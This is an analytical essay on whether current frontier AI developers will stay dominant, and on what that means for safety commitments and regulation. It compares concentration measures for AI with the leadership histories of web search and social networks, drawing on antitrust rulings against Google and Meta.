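# Will today's frontier AI developers remain dominant, and what follows for safety governance

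## What dominance means and how to measure it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or institute that trains models at or near that level. At the end of 2026, a handful of firms, nearly all American or Chinese, do most of this work. People who draft plans for AI safety tend to assume that the same firms will still matter in several years. That assumption can be tested against other technology markets, where some early leaders lasted for decades and others were gone within a few years.

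A promise, law or agreement designed around today's leading developers works only if they, or firms much like them, still lead when it is needed. A voluntary safety commitment, a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep, covers only the firms that made it, so a newcomer can reach the frontier without having made one. Regulation often relies on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, and a threshold set for this year's leaders may fit their successors badly. The temptation to race, meaning to cut time or effort spent on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead, depends on how many rivals are close and how easily the lead changes hands.

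It is unclear whether safety planners should want today's incumbents to keep their positions or lose ground to upstarts. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) describe risks in both outcomes. If one provider becomes too big to fail, the US government may lose some of its power to protect national security. If the market spreads out, it gets harder to control access to powerful systems and to agree on good safety practice.

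### The developers and their positions

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, includes five American developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude. Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which owns Facebook. SpaceXAI, called xAI until SpaceX bought it, makes Grok. Several Chinese firms trail them, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but don't release the parameters.

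On any stated measure, the leader is the firm in first place, and the leading group is that firm plus the few level with it or close behind. Turnover can mean a change of leader or a change in the group's membership, and the difference matters for governance. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. This changed the leader but not the leading group, so any safety promise both firms had made would still have applied to both. If a firm that had made no safety promises joined the group, that promise would no longer cover every leading firm.

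Dominance here means a large market share that a company has held for years and that rivals cannot quickly take away. A very large share in a two-year-old market does not yet qualify. Markets can be compared by their turnover rate, which is the number of changes of leader divided by the number of years in which a change could have happened. This rate is rarely constant. In many markets, leaders change often at first and seldom once the market has settled.

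Whether a lead lasts depends heavily on how hard it is for customers to leave. A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging service, for example, is useless to you if none of your friends have joined. A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the weeks a company spends retesting software built around one developer's models. Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, weakens both. A programmer who already sends hard problems to one model and routine ones to another can move work between them in an afternoon. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Followers can also catch up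 through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Two calculations

Estimates of how concentrated frontier AI is differ widely depending on whether they measure users, revenue, capability, computing power or the number of models released.

The standard summary of a set of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared shares:

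HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in percent. A market of many tiny firms scores near 0 and a market with a single firm scores 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index turns it back into something easier to picture, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies those from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated. A market with five equal firms is therefore highly concentrated (2,000), and one with six is moderately so (1,667). The threshold for high concentration is a convention, and the agencies have changed it. It was 2,500 in the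 2010 guidelines, which five equal firms would not have reached.

Take chatbots in the United States in December 2024. OpenAI calculated its own share at about 85 percent, with Gemini at 7, Claude at 3, and Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot making up the remainder. The estimate is public because a federal judge, Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, quoted it when he decided what to do about Google's illegal monopoly in search. The three named shares give

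85² + 7² + 3² = 7,225 + 49 + 9 = 7,283

and the last 5 points of share add between 12.5 and 25, depending on how Perplexity and Copilot divide them. The total is about 7,300, four times the American line and equivalent to 1.4 equal firms. Nearly all of it comes from ChatGPT, so the result is only as good as that one number, which is OpenAI's own. Had the true share been 75 percent, with the others larger in proportion, the index would have been about 5,800. That is still very high.

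Concentration can also be measured by counting models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes 164 models released in 2025 from an Epoch AI database and calls them frontier models. He calculates each developer's share of those releases, which gives an index of about 490. A developer with 8 of the 164 models has a share of 4.9 percent and adds 24 points, so about twenty developers of that size would produce the whole score. By this measure, frontier AI is one of the least concentrated industries.

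### Why one industry scores both 7,300 and 490

Part of the gap comes from counting releases, which gives a model with hundreds of millions of users the same weight as one that a few hundred researchers download. A developer that publishes ten small variants therefore gets ten times the share of a developer that publishes one flagship model.

The measures also cover different markets. OpenAI's estimate covers American users and names no Chinese product. Chinese organizations released 79 of Akimitsu's 164 models and American ones released 68, so almost half of his count comes from developers missing from the chatbot figure. *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, an article on the American antitrust rules, points out that nobody can apply a concentration threshold before defining the relevant market.

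Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. If 164 models had met that definition in 2025, the top ten would have been replaced about sixteen times in a year, which is hard to believe. Akimitsu's count more likely draws on a wider set, perhaps the models that Epoch AI labels large-scale, which took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. That threshold stays fixed while the frontier moves. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reports two models above it in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone. It projects that, with training compute growing fourfold a year, even models ten times above the threshold would be more than a thousand times smaller than the largest ones by 2026. A low index on such a count shows that many organizations can train a fairly large model, but it is weak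 evidence about how many can train the best one.

Other measures fall between the two extremes. Mehta also quotes Google's estimates of daily queries for March 2025: 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, over 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for Gemini, and smaller numbers for Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity. These give an HHI of about 5,250. OpenAI's estimate from three months earlier gives 7,300, but it omits Meta AI, so the drop reflects the different list of products at least as much as any change in the market.

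Akimitsu also gives a usage figure, about 1,150 for July 2026, based on data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. The largest provider there had a 19 percent share. But OpenRouter's customers almost by definition use more than one provider, and its data exclude people's use of the ChatGPT app. He acknowledges that the figure is a snapshot of a single platform.

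Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers have actually paid. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion a year and OpenAI over $40 billion, in an industry that You and Bye put at around $175 billion in June. Those two shares alone contribute about 1,900 points. If the market consists only of the two firms, the score is about 5,300, so the result again depends mostly on where the market's border is drawn. The revenue figures are also uncertain because they are annualized, which Epoch AI's *AI companies* describes as extrapolating recent revenue, such as last month's, over a year. Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms while OpenAI books only its cut, which widens the apparent gap between them. Revenue is also a poor measure for Google and Meta, whose income from AI is mixed with advertising and much else.

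Computing power is a less direct measure of a developer's hold on customers, but it bears more directly on the ability to build the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Among these five the index is about 2,200, slightly above the 2,000 that five equal firms would score, and including everyone else would lower it. The ranges are wide (1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind), so OpenAI may not be first. The estimates count the chips each developer uses, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Much of the supply chain behind those chips is far more concentrated than the developers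 are.

| What is counted | Scope | HHI | Equal firms | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot share | US, December 2024 | 7,300 | 1.4 | Mehta |
| Daily queries | Six chatbots, March 2025 | 5,250 | 1.9 | Mehta |
| Computing power used | Five US developers, December 2025 | 2,200 | 4.5 | Epoch AI |
| Revenue | Whole industry, mid-2026, two largest developers only | 1,900 | 5.3 | You and Bye |
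| Requests through OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Models released | Worldwide, 2025 | 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu concludes that the model business is competitive among firms. The two rows from his own paper support that conclusion, but the other four do not, because they are all above 1,800.

### Choosing a measure for the question at hand

The table omits capability because developers don't hold shares of it. Capability can instead be measured by how far one developer trails another, usually in months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag depends on the test. In May 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous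 cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks.

Once we know how many months each developer is behind the best model, we can count the developers within, say, six months of it. The U.S. Department of Justice allows the same shortcut in merger cases. Agencies may count significant competitors instead of computing an index, especially when market shares are hard to measure or a clear gap separates the significant competitors from the rest.

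For voluntary commitments, the right measure is the number of developers able to build dangerous models, and market share can be badly misleading. A promise to withhold models that could help someone carry out a serious attack is most valuable when every developer able to build such a model has made it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so a ranking by revenue might leave them out. But their models are about half a year behind in hacking ability, and a developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them.

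The release count is useful to a regulator setting a compute threshold, despite its faults as a guide to the frontier, because it gives some idea of how many organizations a given threshold would cover. If the worry is a defect that reaches millions of people at once, the number of users matters most, and a single firm's conduct may matter more than everyone else's combined. Revenue bears on whether a government could tolerate a developer's failure. For an agreement between states, the firm may be the wrong unit. Grouped by country, Akimitsu's releases score about 5,500 for the first seven months of 2026, though from only 23 models.

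Capability is also the main measure for racing, but here the gap between first and second place matters as well as the size of the group. Revenue and computing power are useful mainly for forecasting capability. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better models bring in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power produces better models, so a firm that is behind on capability but ahead on revenue may not stay behind.

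None of these figures measures dominance, because dominance depends on how long a lead lasts and an HHI only measures concentration at one point in time. If ChatGPT and Gemini swapped shares in the first calculation, the result would still be 7,300, although the leader would have changed. In the same passage where he quoted OpenAI's 85 percent, Mehta found the business "highly competitive", with many new entrants and firms constantly competing for the lead in quality. The two findings can both be accurate, since a firm can hold most of a market that it is about to lose. It takes years to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one, and chatbots have had only four since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, compared with about three decades for search engines.

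## Search engines: early changes of leader, then two decades of Google

Web search began in the mid-1990s with several well-funded companies and no obvious winner. By 2020 Google handled nearly nine in ten US queries. In this section, the leader is the company with the largest share of US search queries, a measure the US courts used when they decided that Google had a monopoly. Good figures for this share start only in 2009, so the evidence for the order of the early leaders is weaker than the evidence for Google's long lead.

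### From Yahoo to Google

The early web had no central index, so people could find a page only by knowing its address or following links to it. Haigh (2007), in *The Web's Missing Links*, describes two kinds of company that rushed to solve this problem. Yahoo had people sort websites into a directory, something like the Yellow Pages. Lycos, Excite and AltaVista built software that automatically indexed the text of web pages. By the late 1990s both kinds had become portals, which offered news, weather, email and shopping in the hope that visitors would stay for hours.

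Search companies raised money easily in those years, even as their losses mounted. Users also switched easily between search engines. Haigh points out that the web was too new for people to have formed habits or brand loyalties. Someone who heard about a better search engine could try it immediately and lost almost nothing by leaving the old one. Google concentrated on search and avoided its rivals' intrusive advertising, just as those rivals were starting to treat search as one feature among many.

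The year Google overtook Yahoo is uncertain. Yahoo still led when the economist Neil Gandal published a study of the market in 2001, and by 2007 Haigh was describing Google as dominant in search. The change probably came early in that period, because Apple's Safari browser seems to have been sending searches to Google since about 2003. However, Haigh's list of the world's four most visited websites has Yahoo first and Google third, so ranking by visits instead of queries might put the change years later.

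Reliable figures begin in 2009. Judge Mehta set them out in his August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites them in defending that ruling on appeal.

| Date | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to about 2000 | Uncertain | Yahoo, Lycos, Excite and AltaVista compete (Haigh) |
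| 2001 | Yahoo, though perhaps not on queries | Gandal's study |
| By 2007 | Google | Google dominates search (Haigh) |
| 2009 | Google | 80% of US queries (U.S. Department of Justice) |
| 2020 | Google | Nearly 90% of US queries, with Microsoft's Bing at 6% (U.S. Department of Justice) |
| September 2025 | Google | No rival has taken share from it (Mehta) |

Only one change of leader, from Yahoo to Google, can be dated even roughly. There may have been earlier ones, but people browsed Yahoo's directory, so its early traffic is hard to compare with queries typed into AltaVista. Any turnover rate for the 1990s is therefore uncertain.

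The 2020 search shares give an HHI of about 8,000, not far above the 7,300 for American chatbots in December 2024. Google had led search for well over a decade by 2020, while ChatGPT had led chatbots for two years by December 2024.

### What a forecaster could have learned in 2001

Gandal found that Yahoo had kept its lead by offering a better product, and that barriers to entry were still low. Both findings may well have been right. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that Yahoo would stay ahead only while its product stayed better, and that any newcomer that replaced it would be just as vulnerable.

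Yahoo lost to a company with better search, but Google was not exposed in the same way because the barriers to competitors rose after it took the lead. Gandal's result described the market of about 2000, when users had few habits and nobody had yet spent billions of dollars on distribution. It could not show how long those conditions would last. Similarly, Mehta's 2025 finding that chatbots had attracted numerous new entrants does not show how long the market will stay that open.

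### Why the lead lasted

Search engines improve as people use them. Each query produces a record of which result the user clicked, how long they stayed on the results page, and whether they came back to try another link. Engineers use these records to decide which sites to index, how to interpret misspellings and how to rank results. The records are especially useful for rare queries. Better results attract more users and bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for engineering and distribution that generate still more queries. Mehta treats this loop as a network effect, although users benefit one another only indirectly, through better results.

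Google had far more user data than its rivals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it received nine times as many queries a day as all of them combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Google trained one of its ranking signals on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. That ratio, about sixteen to one, is consistent with the two firms' shares of queries.

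Google also paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. It began paying Apple for exclusive default placement in Safari in 2005, after growing concerned that Yahoo might replace it there. In 2009 and again in 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose other defaults while keeping its share of Google's advertising revenue, and Google refused. Google had similar contracts with Android phone makers and the big American wireless carriers. By 2021 the payments came to $26.3 billion a year, and about half of all US queries passed through the access points they covered. Another 20 percent came through copies of Google's own Chrome browser that users had downloaded, where Google was also the default.

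Google's payments for default placement were almost four times all its other search costs, which puts those other costs at around $7 billion. Much of a search engine's spending, such as on crawling and indexing the web, doesn't fall in proportion when the engine has fewer users. A rival that matched Google's spending with a fifteenth of its queries would spend fifteen times as much per query.

Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, shows how these obstacles worked together. It raised money, hired staff, built its own index and could answer 60 percent of queries itself. But it couldn't get efficient distribution, and it closed within four years of launching. Investors came to regard search as a "no fly zone". Defaults also held back Apple, the firm best able to afford the fixed costs. Apple had most of the capacity to build a search engine, but Google paid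 it $20 billion in 2022 under their agreement, and Mehta found that these payments discouraged it from trying.

Google disputes how much weight Mehta gave the contracts. Its opening appeal brief argues that Apple and Mozilla chose Google because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Mehta had already accepted part of this argument. He called Google's search engine the best in the industry, attributed some of its mobile share to Microsoft's slow move into phones, and found that the contracts contributed significantly to Google's monopoly but were not the only cause.

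### Paying people to use Bing

It is hard to tell from market data how much of Google's share comes from defaults and how much from preference, because most people have only ever used the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate the two, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited 2,354 desktop users from an online survey panel, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers kept one group as a control and randomly assigned the others to three treatments.

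| Group | What happened | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | They had to pick a default search engine, with help setting it up | 1.2% moved to Bing |
| Switch bonus | They were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to pick a default without payment | 58% accepted, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
| Default change | They were offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then heard nothing more | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing after two months |

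The first result seems to vindicate Google. If people were staying only because switching was a nuisance, many should have switched when guided through the choice, but almost none did. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect at 1.1 percentage points in the working paper from a year earlier.

Yet a third of the people who were paid to try Bing then chose to keep it. They may have been less attached to Google than those who turned the money down, so a fairer comparison counts everyone who received the offer. About 19 percent of that whole group chose Bing, compared with 1.2 percent of those who had to choose without trying it. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Google's default position seems to work largely by keeping people from trying Bing and learning this.

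Inattention also matters. In the default-change group, 42 percent of those still on Bing at the end said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered, and 38 percent preferred it. Using a model fitted to all the results, the researchers estimated that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive and that switching costs in the narrow sense were negligible. Very few individuals therefore change search engine on a desktop computer, even though it takes almost no effort.

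For some of the Bing users, the extension also reversed the order of the ordinary search results, so that the most relevant came last. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. With a standard error of 2.9, that estimate is too noisy to rule out either no effect or a fall of about 9 points. Google's internal tests also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. A slightly better product was therefore unlikely to displace Google, whatever effect one had on Yahoo in 2000.

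Allcott and colleagues used the model to estimate what different remedies would do to Bing's share of the two-firm desktop market, which starts at 11 percent:

- Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise it to 24 percent. The 2025 version had estimated 26.
- A screen asking Chrome users to choose a search engine at installation would add 1.3 percentage points.
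- Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points, but would cost consumers the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many of them strongly prefer Google.
- Making Bing the default first and showing the choice screen later would take 15 points from Google and leave consumers about as well off as before.

Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if all these frictions were removed. The contracts could still be important, because the main estimates compare the two search engines at their present quality, and Google's present quality reflects twenty years of extra data and revenue. Experiments on today's users can't show what Bing or Yahoo might have become if either had been Apple's default since 2005.

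The researchers are more skeptical than Mehta about the value of data. Using Bing's own search logs, they estimated that access to all of Google's click and query data would raise the share of searches in which a Bing user clicks a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The gains are logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, roughly a third of a percentage point if Google has about fifteen times Bing's data. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest. The estimate also applies to Bing, which already has a lot of data, whereas Mehta found that even a little data can meaningfully improve a search engine that has hardly any.

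All of this evidence comes from survey participants using desktop computers, where Google is somewhat weaker than on phones. The participants were also richer and better educated than average. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Whether chatbots are ending Google's lead

No witness at the first Google trial testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the later hearing on remedies put it at the center of the case. In his September 2025 opinion, Judge Mehta found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have looked up with a search engine, but that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines.

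The evidence on usage was mixed. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US queries had grown by 1.5 to 2 percent since it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. People also still used search engines to reach particular websites and to shop. Most queries carry no advertising, so chatbots could take many of them from Google before taking much of its revenue.

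These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and chatbots change quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice's October 2026 brief still calls chatbots a potential threat to Google's dominance, but this is weak evidence about search use in 2026. The brief is quoting Mehta's opinion from the year before, and the government has a legal interest in presenting Google as both dominant and vulnerable.

Google could also keep first place in search while search itself becomes less important. Mehta did not treat chatbots and search engines as full substitutes. If half of all questions moved to ChatGPT, a table of search leaders would still put Google first, but its share of a combined market for answering questions would fall sharply.

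Mehta wrote his remedies with that possibility in mind. He barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment that December, extended the remedies to chatbots that answer questions on a wide range of topics. In it, Mehta wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble being recertified each year to receive the data. The search ruling may therefore help one leading AI developer, OpenAI, compete with another, Google.

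Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice screen, and he let it keep paying for default placement, provided that its partners can change the default every year. If the experiment is a good guide, these terms alone will not move Google out of first place. They rely partly on data sharing, which had little effect in the researchers' model, and they leave Google able to outbid everyone for the defaults, which had a large effect. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it could pay more. He rejected a ban on payments mainly because it might harm the companies that receive them.

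Google has appealed to have the monopoly finding thrown out, and the government has appealed to get the payment ban that Mehta refused. The case history in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* shows that Google filed on January 16, 2026 and asked for a pause in the data sharing, and that the Justice Department and the states filed on February 3. The court had not scheduled oral argument by October 21, although Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a date as early as December 9. The government argues that delay favors Google, because it can use its monopoly profits to hold off chatbots while they are still new. But even if the court banned all payments, Apple could still choose Google without being paid.

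## Social networks: how MySpace fell and why Facebook lasted

By 2009, the lead among social networks in the United States had passed from Friendster to MySpace and then to Facebook, even though network effects ought to make the largest network very hard to displace. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, has been at or near the top ever since.

### Two changes of leader by 2009

*Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) identifies SixDegrees as the first site to combine personal profiles with lists of friends that others could browse. It opened in 1997, attracted millions of users and closed in 2000. Most people at the time had too few friends online to make it useful.

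Friendster opened in 2002 and had 300,000 users before the press began covering it in May 2003. MySpace started later in 2003. Teenagers joined in large numbers in 2004, and News Corporation bought it for $580 million in July 2005. MySpace probably passed Friendster in the United States in 2004 or early 2005, though that date is a guess based on the order of events rather than visitor counts.

The next change is much better documented. The firms Nielsen and comScore estimated each site's monthly visitors. The earliest figures below come from Fortt (2007), in *Nielsen*. The later ones are comScore's, from InternetNews' *Facebook Surges Past MySpace in U.S* and Adweek's *Facebook Blows By MySpace*.

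| Month | MySpace, US visitors | Facebook, US visitors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 58.8 million | 19.5 million | Fortt |
| May 2008 | 73.7 million | 35.6 million | InternetNews |
| May 2009 | 70.24 million | 70.29 million | InternetNews |
| June 2009 | 68.4 million | 77 million | Adweek |

Facebook took the worldwide lead about a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook edges its way past MySpace* dates the change to May 2008, when Facebook had 123.9 million visitors and MySpace had 114.6 million. International Business Times' *More Americans prefer Facebook over MySpace* dates it to August.

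In October 2007 MySpace had three times Facebook's American audience, but Facebook's had grown by 125 percent in a year and MySpace's by 19 percent. At those rates, the two sites would have drawn level in about July 2009, two months after they actually did. The estimate is this close partly by luck, since Nielsen and comScore counted audiences differently and both sites later grew more slowly than those rates.

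### Why network effects did not save Friendster or MySpace

Facebook overtook MySpace while MySpace's US audience was shrinking only slightly. In the year to May 2009, that audience fell by 3.5 million, while Facebook's grew by 34.7 million. Newcomers to MySpace may have offset some departures, but most of Facebook's new visitors were probably either new to social networks or using both sites. Both were free, so someone could keep a MySpace page to follow bands and open a Facebook account for college friends.

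A network's total size also matters less when people mostly want to reach others they already know. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004, spread to other colleges and admitted the general public in 2006. It could be the most useful network on a campus while it was still tiny nationally. Similarly, Friendster's popularity soared in the Philippines, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia even as it faded in the United States.

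Friendster also drove people away. Its servers kept failing, and users found their bosses and former classmates looking at the same profile as their close friends. The company deleted joke profiles that many people enjoyed and expelled indie bands for breaking its profile rules. When a rumor spread that Friendster would start charging, users messaged one another on the site to recommend MySpace and other rivals, so the connections that had attracted people also helped them leave.

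The causes of MySpace's decline are less clear. The history by boyd and Ellison ends in 2007, when MySpace was still ahead in the United States. It describes a panic about sexual predators on the site after News Corporation bought it. Research suggested the fears were exaggerated, and the panic can't explain why Facebook grew so fast.

Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, modeled how departures spread through a network. Suppose each friend on the site gives a user a benefit b, and staying active costs the user c in time and effort. A user with N friends there stays only if

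bN > c, or equivalently N > c/b

If c/b is 2, people with fewer than three friends on the site leave. Some of their friends then drop below three and leave too, and this continues until everyone who remains has at least three friends who also remain. In the paper's small example, nine users have enough friends at the start, but only four stay. Even a popular user is at risk if most of his friends have few other friends on the site. A bad redesign can start the process by raising c, and a good rival presumably raises c too, because it gives people something else to do with their time.

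The researchers applied the model to an archive of 117 million Friendster accounts, collected by the Internet Archive just before the network closed in 2011. They found periods when the drawbacks of membership outweighed the benefits for new users, which they interpret as a precursor of the collapse. They also found that the same increase in drawbacks would drive out different shares of users on different networks, depending on how tightly the users were connected. The model describes how a decline spreads but not what starts it, and it assumes that every user faces the same drawbacks and gets the same benefit from each friend.

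### How Facebook kept its lead

Facebook had almost 850 million monthly users worldwide by the end of 2011 and more than 3 billion by 2025. Its size alone can't explain why it lasted, since MySpace had been the largest network too. Facebook also bought promising rivals, including the two-year-old photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust regulator, approved both purchases at the time.

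News Corporation bought MySpace when it was the leading network and lost the lead within four years. Facebook was already the leader when it bought firms that might have overtaken it, including Instagram. Nobody can know how an independent Instagram would have done, because Facebook's money and engineers helped it grow. But because Facebook owned Instagram, users could move to a newer app without changing which companies led the market. Products can therefore be replaced much more often than the firms that own them.

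TikTok was harder to deal with. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and had 93 million monthly users there by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. Its main feed, where users spend over 70 percent of their time, consists of short videos that an algorithm selects based on what each person likes. New users don't need friends on the app, so the network of friends that protected Facebook against other social networks was little help against TikTok. That network was also out of date, since many people's Facebook friends were by then classmates and acquaintances they no longer cared about.

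As TikTok spread, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta responded by adding Reels, a close copy of TikTok, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and it spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. Meta kept its audience partly by making its apps much more like TikTok.

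### The ruling in FTC v. Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that the company had held a monopoly since 2011 and protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It proposed a market called "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. This market consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. The FTC excluded TikTok and YouTube because it considered them entertainment.

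Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. To define the market, he asked whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram could profit from making them about 5 percent worse, for example by adding advertisements, or would lose too many users. Nobody had measured that directly, so he looked at what people did when one of the apps became costly or unavailable.

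| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India's ban on TikTok, from 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram, against no change and about 25% in a comparison group built from other countries |
| Meta outage, October 2021 (several hours) | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
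| TikTok's US shutdown, January 2025 (half a day) | Used Instagram 58 to 72% more and Facebook 10 to 12% more |

Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist testifying for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phones for four weeks, and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. To see which apps were real substitutes, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. Among people cutting back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. Hardly any other app had a ratio much above 1.

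These results make it hard to justify leaving TikTok out. They also show that Facebook's closest substitute was Instagram, which Facebook had bought. Meta had made the two apps more alike by then, so this doesn't prove that they were close substitutes in 2012.

Outages and bans remove a product entirely, so they are a poor test of what happens when it gets slightly worse. The FTC also argued that once a monopolist has raised its price as far as it can, its customers will turn even to poor substitutes, which makes the market look more competitive than it is. Antitrust lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy. Boasberg accepted that each piece of evidence had flaws, but all of it supported the same conclusion, and the FTC had offered no measurements of substitution of its own.

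He then calculated shares of the time Americans spent on the apps. Meta had about 30 percent of a market that included TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, its share was 54 percent, according to the FTC's expert, and seemed to be falling. Courts have generally wanted a share of at least 65 percent, and often more than 70, before finding a monopoly.

The ruling depended as much on the date as on how the market was defined. The FTC sued under a law that allows it to seek an injunction only against a company that is breaking the law or about to, so it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. Boasberg wrote that personal social networking may have been a market of its own in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. His ruling therefore leaves open whether Facebook had a monopoly for much of its time as the leading social network.

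Challenging the purchases when they happened would have required less proof. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, by Rancour, Schwartz and colleagues, notes that agencies trying to block a merger between competitors can typically presume harm once the combined market share reaches 30 percent.

The FTC filed notice of an appeal on January 20, 2026. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, reported that the agency was contesting both the facts and the law, and that observers thought the ruling would be difficult to overturn. An FTC spokesman said that Meta's market power was clearly visible in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), but this helps the FTC only if the appeals court accepts an earlier date for assessing that power. In October, the FTC was still asking the court to revive the case,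 according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the FTC originally sought to split Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp into separate companies. Such a split could change the ranking of companies even if no users switched services.

### How many times the lead has changed since 2009

Whether Facebook's reign is unbroken depends on which apps belong in the market and on whether the ranking is of apps or companies.

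| Market | Ranked by | Leader in 2025 | Changes since May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FTC's four apps | Company | Meta | None |
| Those four plus TikTok | Company | Meta on the FTC expert's data, uncertain on other data | None, or at least one |
| Those four plus TikTok | App | TikTok on some data | Probably at least one |
| Those four plus TikTok and YouTube | Company | Uncertain | Unknown |

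The uncertainty comes mostly from a second set of usage data, which Meta buys from an outside firm. In those data, people in the United States and Canada spend more time on TikTok than on either Facebook or Instagram, and Meta's share of the market excluding YouTube is 42 percent instead of 54. Because 42 percent is less than half, another company could have a larger share. Boasberg gave these data less weight because they have known inaccuracies.

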